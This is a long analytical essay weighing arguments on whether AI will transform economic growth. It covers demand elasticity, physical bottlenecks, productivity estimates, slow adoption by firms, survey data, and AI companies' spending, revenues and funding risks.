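The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in purchases divided by the percentage fall in price, for a small price cut. If the elasticity ε stays constant and computing becomes ten times cheaper, people buy 10^ε times as much, and total spending changes by a factor of 10^(ε−1).

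| Price elasticity | Spending if computing is 10 times cheaper | Spending if it is 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Down 37% | Down 75% |
| 0.95 | Down 11% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.05 | Up 12% | Up 41% |
| 1.2 | Up 58% | 4 times as much |

Computing takes a growing share of the economy if the elasticity is above 1 and a shrinking share if it is below 1. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because he thought growth could continue at its familiar rate of about 3 per cent only if the elasticity stayed very close to 1. He suspected that it was slightly above 1, since businesses had been putting more of their investment into information technology. He concluded in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) that the singularity was still best considered science fiction, but that even a small chance of such fast growth was worth planning for.

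The table suggests that spending changes fairly gradually as the elasticity crosses 1. At an elasticity of 1.05, a thousandfold fall in price over twenty years raises spending by 41 per cent, which is less than 2 per cent a year. An economy's elasticity could be slightly above or below 1 for decades with little noticeable effect.

Quiggin reposted the review twice in late 2026. In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. In a new introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he applies the argument to tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Tokens are getting much cheaper and demand is growing fast, but he doubts it is growing fast enough to pay for the data centres. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform coding and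 mathematics and leave many other fields largely alone, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

Technology companies are betting that AI will transform economic growth. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if the companies see a chance of a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending is evidence of what the companies expect, but companies have overinvested before.

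Quiggin's argument is hardest to apply to AI that can do new things. In 2005, nobody could buy a machine that wrote working programs from short descriptions, at any price. Once machines can do this, demand for computing rises even if its price hasn't changed. Past elasticities are therefore a poor guide to demand for superhuman AI. Quiggin partly accepts this, since he says AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents became real.

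### What can't thinking do by itself?

Some bottlenecks would remain even if people wanted everything AI could offer. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times that intelligence alone can't cure cancer, because living bodies take years to respond to an experiment. Intelligence may help a larger share of experiments succeed, he writes, but it can't remove that delay.

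He points to the Manhattan Project, where the uranium and plutonium plants accounted for about $1.6 billion of the total cost of almost $2 billion. If the physics had cost nothing, the bomb would have been only about 4 per cent cheaper. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been made without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have made it.

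The physics was a small share of the cost, but the plants would have been useless without it. The project built plants that enriched uranium by several methods, partly because nobody knew in advance which would work. A more intelligent designer might have picked the best method and saved some of the $1.6 billion. Thinking can reduce physical work in this way, but the project would still have needed to build at least one plant.

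Dario Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, but Mukunda notes that Amodei has made a similar point about physical limits. Amodei wrote in 2024 that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them, and that it isn't clear superintelligence would help much. Slow physical steps such as collecting that data limit the gains from faster thinking, unless AI finds a way to skip or shorten those steps.

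The physical economy also limits how fast AI workers could multiply. For the whole economy to grow at 30 per cent a year with the same mix of goods, the number of houses, ships and factories would have to double every 2.6 years. Measured growth could be very fast without that doubling if people mostly wanted things that need little material, such as software or new medicines. Robots that build factories would speed up physical production, but most of AI's current successes are in work done on a screen.

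### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that he expected AI to take over or assist by the average saving on those tasks. *AI's phony war?*, from Faster, Please!, contrasts his figure with what technology bosses promise.

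He started with a study that found AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy, weighted by pay. Another study suggested that automating about 23 per cent of such tasks would be profitable within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments with writers, customer service staff and others suggested that AI cuts labour costs by 27 per cent on average. Since labour is only about half the cost of a task, the overall saving is about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying this by the share of tasks gives a rise of about 0.66 per cent over the ten years in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. He reduced this to about 0.53 per cent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

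The result depends most on how many tasks firms automate. If they automated all of the exposed 20 per cent, the same calculation would give 2.9 per cent over ten years, more than four times as much but still only about 0.3 points a year. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for a decade. Its estimate is higher mainly because its economists assumed AI would affect many more tasks and save more on each.

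In Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Acemoglu gets small gains because he assumes AI won't do new things. Multiplying task shares by cost savings leaves out advances such as a drug for an untreatable disease. Acemoglu did consider scientific breakthroughs but didn't expect them to matter much within ten years. That assumption looks weaker after AI's mathematical results of 2026, although a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations won't raise output soon. His estimate is reasonable for the AI of 2024, used mostly for existing tasks, but it didn't cover superhuman AI and so can't settle whether such AI would transform growth.

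### Nordhaus's tests and the latest figures

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate, looked for signs of a singularity in economic data. He defined it as a point after which growth rises sharply because computing and AI improve ever faster. He thought the key question was how easily information could substitute for other inputs. In one simulation, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays the same.

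Nordhaus derived six indicators from this model. According to Overcoming Bias, the best estimates for four of the six pointed in the opposite direction from what he would expect before a singularity. Productivity growth, for instance, was slowing. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but slowly. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* reports his conclusion that a singularity would not come before 2100. He published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

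Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of the six signs.

| Nordhaus's sign | What it would do before a singularity | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution of capital for labour | Be easy (elasticity above 1) | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth | Rise | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Still rising on its old trend |
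| Capital relative to output | Rise, perhaps faster and faster | Not tracked |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rise | Equipment back to its early-2000s level; software and R&D rising |
| Productivity gains missing from official accounts | Grow | Not tracked |

The Stanford researchers stopped using the ratio of capital to output as a test for a singularity because they don't think a singularity would have to raise it. If machines keep getting better, each unit of capital produces more, and the ratio could eventually fall. If they are right, a falling ratio is not good evidence against a singularity.

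The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker adds other measures, including interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. The July 2026 edition rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, with no decisive evidence overall. The two rated strong were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. Both were rising long before generative AI, but the method compares recent figures with 2010 levels, so it counts a continuing trend as evidence. Only the rating for interest rates has changed since an earlier edition, from neutral to mild.

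One of the added measures is directly relevant to whether machines can produce more machines. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that eventually goes to the owners of capital, rather than to workers, along the whole supply chain. If the share were 100 per cent, machines would be making electronics without any paid human work. The share has been flat or falling slightly.

Ordinary growth figures don't support the case for a singularity either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that American growth exceeded 3.5 per cent in only two years between 2002 and 2024, in 2004 at the start of the housing bubble and in 2021 during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil admitted in his 2024 book that the productivity figures were a puzzle for his thesis.

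The figures for 2025 looked better. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, calculated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent that year, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling this a "productivity revival" and a sign of AI's power. It also quotes an economist at Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter while employment fell. But Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that productivity began to improve well before most people used AI, and suggests that a shortage of workers led firms to invest in labour-saving equipment. The Stanford tracker's neutral rating is consistent with Brynjolfsson's figure, because productivity growth has been that high before, including in the late 1990s, and one good year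 isn't enough to tell an effect of AI from an ordinary upswing.

The economy had not begun to transform by mid-2026, even though AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. We would expect this if the weak-links argument is right, but it's also compatible with a later explosion. If growth takes off only when machines can do nearly every task, the data will look fairly ordinary until shortly before that happens. Nordhaus's tests, though good at detecting a gradual approach to a singularity, therefore provide little evidence against a sudden one.

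### Why haven't the two sides persuaded each other?

Economists mostly expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points a year to growth, while technologists expect much more, in some cases as much as 30 points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the gap to three assumptions that people can already test. If that is right, better data should bring the two sides together, which discussion alone has not done.

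In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 per cent and the median AI expert 25 per cent. The participants then read one another's arguments, and the institute rewarded them for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. The gap widened, as the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent while the experts' stayed at 25 per cent.

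Perhaps they hadn't given the question enough attention, since they had dozens of others to answer. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent 20 to 80 hours over two months on one another's arguments. They had to summarise the opposing view well enough to satisfy the people who held it. Their forecasts still didn't converge, so misunderstanding can't be the main reason they disagreed.

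The Asterisk essay, written by a sceptic of explosive growth, suggests that the arguments on both sides are weak. Jones and Tonetti's model can produce either normal or explosive growth, depending on the assumptions, so people who already expect one or the other can reasonably keep expecting it after reading the arguments. Their starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. An economist has seen computers and the internet arrive without lifting growth above 3 per cent for long, while an AI researcher has seen machines do one supposedly impossible task after another.

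Both kinds of experience are relevant, but neither includes a machine that can do almost any job. Growth figures are also a slow way to find out who is right. A more informative test would be whether AI begins to do the jobs that economists name as weak links, such as building work, nursing and running a clinical trial, without needing a person for the last tenth of the work.

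## Does slow adoption delay a singularity?

A machine that can do a job has no effect until somebody uses it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households after its invention, can take decades. Sceptics who argue from diffusion accept that AI may become very capable, but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as organisations can change.

A hospital that wants software to warn doctors when a patient is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has to connect the software to its records, train staff to respond, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for a missed warning. It also has to gather data on whether the software works for its own patients. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* uses a sepsis model from Epic, a medical records company, to illustrate why AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In 2021 Andrew Wong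 and colleagues tested this widely used model at a hospital system in Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, so a hospital that took years to adopt it would have lost little.

### How factories took up electricity

The usual historical comparison comes from the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations had opened in New York and London by 1881. But in 1900 electricity still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, and it took roughly another two decades to reach half.

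According to History News Network, a single huge steam engine powered a whole production line, so owners stacked several floors around it and ran every machine from drive belts turning at the same speed. When electric motors arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with one and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy, but people worked much as before. Some factories then gave each group of machines its own motor.

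The large gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. According to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, a Faster, Please! article, factories started adopting it in the 1920s. Without overhead shafts, a firm could use a lighter, single-storey building, arrange machines in the order the work required, and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the energy savings less important than the extra output firms got from the same labour and capital.

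David blames much of the delay on old factories that still worked. If a new plant costs $400,000 and saves $20,000 a year, it takes twenty years to pay for itself, so the owner may sensibly wait until the old one wears out. Manufacturing productivity in the United States accelerated markedly only after the First World War. David and Wright attribute this to the new kind of factory in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

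A firm can try a chatbot without rebuilding its premises, so the first stage of adoption should be much quicker than it was for the electric motor. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that people have taken up generative AI, which produces text, images or code, about as fast as they did personal computers in the 1980s. But the electric motor did little for productivity until firms had reorganised around it, and cheap software doesn't remove the need to reorganise.

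### Why productivity can fall first

A firm that reorganises around a new machine loses output before it gains any. Suppose it has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because the accounts don't count better procedures as output. If all 100 workers then return to production and make 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, although the firm is only a fifth more productive than at the start.

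Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate how much investment in new procedures, skills and similar assets American statistics had missed. Counting the missed investment tied to computer hardware and software raises the estimated level of productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent. In the 2018 version of the paper, they found that the equivalent effect for AI was small but growing.

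The J-curve explains how a valuable technology can look useless in productivity figures for years. A useless technology would produce the same poor figures at first. Weak productivity growth is therefore poor evidence against AI's value, but it isn't evidence that a boom is coming. Data on whether firms are redesigning their work would help distinguish the two cases.

### AI as normal technology

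Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish AI methods, such as language models, from applications built on them, such as coding assistants, and from adoption, when people and firms decide to use those applications. Methods can improve every few months while adoption takes years. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades and remain a tool under human control.

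Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption is limited to an especially slow pace in safety-critical work, because an error there can kill someone or ruin a company. A more capable model doesn't automatically remove that limit. In a July talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His measures of reliability include whether a system gives consistent results and whether it can detect its own failures.

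Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore be worth very different amounts. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person an hour. One system always succeeds at seven known tasks and always fails at the other three, so a person does those three and the firm saves seven hours. Another has a 30 per cent chance of failing at each task, so somebody has to check everything. If each check takes half an hour, the firm spends five hours checking and, on average, three hours redoing failed work. It saves only two hours with the second system, although most benchmarks would give both systems 70 per cent.

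Narayanan and Kapoor have refined their position since 2025. In the July talk, Narayanan divides adoption into early adoption, when people try the tools, and adaptation, when firms, jobs and laws are reorganised. He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software. He also says the framework is right "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. That exception is important because people who expect a singularity are predicting recursive self-improvement.

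The companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that readers won over by the disappointing release of GPT-5 may not have understood the argument. A single model, weak or strong, neither supports nor refutes a claim about decades of social change. It would be strong evidence against the theory if large hospitals, courts and banks reorganised around AI within a few years.

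So far the job market fits their view. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon outperform radiologists and said hospitals should stop training them, but Narayanan reports that the number of radiologists has grown. The journalist Derek Thompson, who doubts the rest of the theory, also finds that employment and wages are rising in jobs that recently seemed vulnerable.

### How many firms use AI?

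In the most representative survey of American firms, the US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. Between 17 and 20 per cent said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In May the share was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees. By the end of July, the share for all firms was 22 per cent, four points higher than at the start of the year, according to Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

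At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2030. This estimate only extends a short series in a straight line, but firms' plans suggest a similar pace, with adoption rising another three percentage points in the six months after July. Such plans have been fairly accurate before. Early in 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched that, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026).

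Adoption figures from before and after November 2025 can't be compared directly, because the Census Bureau changed its question that month from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use "in any business function". Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old question and estimated that adoption, weighted by firms' number of employees, had slipped to 11 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used the new question and gives 32 per cent with the same weighting for November to January. Firms can't have tripled their use in a few weeks, so most of the jump must come from the wording.

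The working paper also shows that AI use is shallow. Of the firms that use AI, 57 per cent use it in three or fewer business functions. Only 2 per cent of firms reported cutting jobs because of it. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most firms that don't use AI think it doesn't apply to what they do. Some may be right about present systems, but factory owners in 1900 could have said the same about electric motors, which later became standard in factories.

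Other surveys give much higher figures. The National Bureau of Economic Research surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on the results, 69 per cent of the firms used some form of AI, but 89 per cent had seen no effect on productivity over three years. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI but only about 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who sign up for business training are probably keener than average to adopt AI.

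Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

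The share of respondents who credited AI with at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent, the same as in 2025, although 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive. Only about 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of earnings to AI and called its impact significant. Their organisations were more likely to have redesigned work around AI, which fits the history of electrification, though well-run firms may simply be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI. Many respondents were senior executives, who may not know exactly how much profit comes from AI.

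The table puts the main adoption figures side by side.

| Who answered | When | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms of all sizes | July 2026 | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 22% |
| Executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | Any AI technology in the firm | 69% |
| Graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme | August 2026 | AI in the business | 86% |
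| McKinsey's respondents | May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

### More code, but few more finished programs

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work may show what will happen later in other fields. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools in private. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised until a task is finished.

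| What the researchers counted | Output with all the tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks as the work gets closer to a finished product. Demirer and his colleagues think the bottleneck is the people who still have to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so more code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. Narayanan guesses that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If that third took no time and the same elasticity applied to the whole job, output could rise by at most about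 70 per cent.

They also found that new apps have become more common on four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but that people didn't spend more time on new apps overall, judging by the ratings and downloads in each app's first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

This is an observational study, and developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to start a busy project. The researchers tried to account for this by matching people on their previous 12 weeks of activity and checking that tools without AI didn't produce the same effect. A bigger limitation is that they can't see most of the software that companies write for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI. Some of the missing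 output may therefore be internal software that app stores don't record.

### Why users and revenue can grow much faster

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms. Sam Altman said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of respondents in an American household survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18 per cent of firms said they used AI.

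AI companies' revenue has grown quickly too. Anthropic announced that its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. In November, Altman said OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of the year.

These figures don't contradict the Census Bureau's. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, without legal approval, and the Census working paper finds workers using AI at some firms that haven't formally adopted it. The Census Bureau also counts a firm once, whether it uses AI to draft one email or runs thousands of agents. If the share of firms using AI rises from 18 to 22 per cent while each user spends four times as much, total spending grows almost fivefold. $20 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of the American economy, so an AI company can grow enormously before its growth is visible in national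 statistics.

A technology can also have many users who each use it only a little. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The estimate dates from 2024, before agents could work for long on their own, so the share of hours is probably higher now.

### Can slow hospitals hold up an AI laboratory?

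Good evidence shows that organisations adapt slowly, but it mainly bears on the last claim in the chain, that the world changes quickly once machines surpass people. Slow adoption would delay the earlier steps only if it also slowed research in the laboratories.

An AI company can use its new model on the day it finishes training, or earlier. Its staff already know how to work with AI, and they can use the model to write code without waiting for other industries to adopt it. In 2026, while about four in five American firms reported no recent use of AI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. AI companies also have bottlenecks, as the GitHub study suggests, but slow adoption by courts and clinics doesn't cause them.

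*AI as Normal Technology* gives a reason why progress might depend on adoption. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a reply to it, the essay argues that AI needs real-world experience to improve, so each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. The reply also mentions a counterargument, that an AI that becomes extremely good at coding may develop general skills that carry over to other fields without much feedback.

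How much AI needs real-world experience to improve depends on the kind of work. Companies needed years of driving on public roads to build self-driving cars, and nobody can use a benchmark to learn how a court handles unusual evidence. But AI improved at mathematics without needing customers, and a laboratory can test a new training method on its own computers. AI research depends much less on outside experience than medicine does, so a system could become superhuman at AI research while it was still mediocre at running a hospital.

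Narayanan answers that such a system wouldn't transform the world at once. He thinks self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, since a computer can measure both, but he doubts that it would replace human creativity, which nobody knows how to test. New medicines would still need clinical trials, which he says often take 10 to 15 years. This is a strong argument against expecting sudden mass unemployment or instant cures, but a much weaker one against expecting a loss of control, because a dangerous system might not need anyone to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI.

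A better reply for the sceptic is that laboratories depend on the outside world for money. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs were already constraining their use of AI, and customers who see no effect on profit may eventually stop increasing their spending. Suppose a laboratory spends a fixed share of its revenue on research and needs eight times its present budget to build a system that can take over that research. It would reach that budget in three years if revenue doubled every year, and in six if slow adoption meant that revenue doubled only every two years. A delay of decades would require revenue to stall, or the necessary budget to be thousands of times the present one. Investors can also provide money in advance, as long as they expect the customers to come.

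Laboratories also need suppliers and permission. Chips, power stations and data centres take time to build, however quickly a laboratory adopts its own models. Faster adoption could also make permission harder to get. Narayanan warned his audience of AI researchers that if they simply accept that AI will do much of their work, the political backlash could be stronger than any so far.

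## Could money, power supply or politics stop the advance?

Some sceptics argue that recent AI progress depended on increasing spending and computing power at a rate that nobody can keep up.

Suppose the best model costs $1 billion to train and the cost triples every year. After four years the best model would cost $81 billion, while an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would have grown by about 13 per cent. After ten years the model would cost $59 trillion, about half of what the world now produces in a year, so the tripling has to stop before then.

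Actual costs have grown a little more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which is 33-fold in four years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that total capital investment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. If that grew by 84 per cent every year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the present American economy.

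Growth in spending will therefore probably slow before the end of the decade. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would already be a slower rise. But AI could reach human level before the slowdown and could keep improving afterwards.

### What happens when spending levels off

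AI can improve on a constant budget because chips get cheaper and researchers find methods that need less computing power. Multiplying the budget by these two gains gives what researchers call effective computing power. The table assumes that a dollar buys 35 per cent more computing each year, roughly the trend Epoch AI has measured. The gain from better methods is much less certain. Tadepalli's pooled estimate was 2.5-fold a year, but his sources disagree widely, so the table includes other rates. The last column compares the number of doublings per year.

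| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective computing, budget tripling | Effective computing, budget flat | Share of the old pace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 times a year | 1.4 times a year | 21% |
| 1.5-fold | 6.1 times | 2 times | 39% |
| 2.5-fold | 10 times | 3.4 times | 53% |
| 5-fold | 20 times | 6.8 times | 63% |

Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI would advance about half as fast once budgets stopped growing. That may be too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test more efficient methods, and a flat budget would give them less of it than they had come to expect. However, AI systems could speed up progress by doing more of the research.

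### Can AI pay for itself?

Budgets can grow for longer if customers pay for them. The evidence on this varies a lot in quality. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, publishes its own results. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) and Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* take Anthropic's figures from the documents it filed before it went public in November 2026.

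OpenAI hasn't filed such documents. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives a figure for OpenAI's revenue that comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI declined to comment. In September, Axios had reported nearly $70 billion, also from unnamed sources, so at least one of the two reports is probably wrong or measures something different. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* repeats OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which a journalist made public.

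| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year | Company results |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | One unnamed source |
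| OpenAI's revenue and costs, 2025 | $13.1 billion and $34 billion | Press reports of its accounts |

Anthropic's customers now cover most of its costs. Its spending on computing fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the latter period, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because investors' convertible notes had risen in value. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

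These results are still fragile. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, between April and June. The company lost $567 million in the next quarter. Five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, and Goldman Sachs doesn't expect it to have positive free cash flow over a full year until 2030.

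Anthropic has also promised to buy a great deal of computing power. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, found $518 billion of largely non-cancellable commitments in a draft prospectus from September. The New York Times later counted up to $807 billion over the coming decade, including deals that depend on conditions such as suppliers delivering on time. Spread evenly, $807 billion is about $81 billion a year, as much as Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. The company can afford that only if its revenue keeps growing.

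Some of the industry's revenue is also money that suppliers have invested in their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker records $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 13 per cent, and both sell it computing power. Thousands of other firms pay for Anthropic's Claude, so the demand isn't fake. But when suppliers fund their customers, a fall in confidence could reduce investment and sales at the same time.

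Investors have already become more cautious. The four big technology companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after their October results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites Financial Times figures showing that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in during the quarter, after a $36.4 billion surplus a year earlier. The companies can no longer pay for everything out of profits, so Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta up to $95 billion.

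Three weeks after that fall, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. The money hadn't run out by late November 2026, but the boom now depends on lenders and investors outside the technology companies.

### The AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed before. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM used a computer to translate more than 60 Russian sentences into English, and predicted that machine translation would be a solved problem within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the American government, known as ALPAC, concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The government, which had spent about $20 million on it, then stopped most of the funding.

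Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that no part of the field had produced the major impact promised, and support ended at all but a few universities. The American military's research agency cancelled a $3 million-a-year speech project at Carnegie Mellon University, partly because the program understood people only if they used words in a particular order. Another reason for the American cuts was that Congress had told the agency in 1969 to concentrate on research with a direct military use.

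Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists. Japan's government set aside $850 million for machines that would hold conversations, translate languages and reason like people. Companies also bought expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language. By 1987 ordinary computers could do the same work for less, and the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year. Expert systems proved costly to update and failed in unusual situations, and Japan's project ended without reaching its most ambitious goals.

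In the first AI winter, most AI funding came from a few government agencies, so one damning report could end a whole line of research. AI companies now have millions of paying users. Programmers would keep paying for coding assistants even if investors lost interest in superintelligence, because the assistants already do useful work.

In another respect, the field is more vulnerable to funding cuts than it was during the AI winters. Research was cheap then, so professors such as Hinton could keep working on neural networks with a few students. Nobody can train a leading model today on a professor's budget, so a cut in funding would immediately affect the largest experiments.

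### How long would a financial bust delay AI?

The dot-com crash is probably a better comparison than the AI winters because, like the current AI boom, it involved private investors and a product people wanted. The Nasdaq share index fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to recover. Internet use kept growing throughout, partly over cables laid by companies that had gone bankrupt. AI chips would be less useful after a crash than those cables were, because they become outdated within several years.

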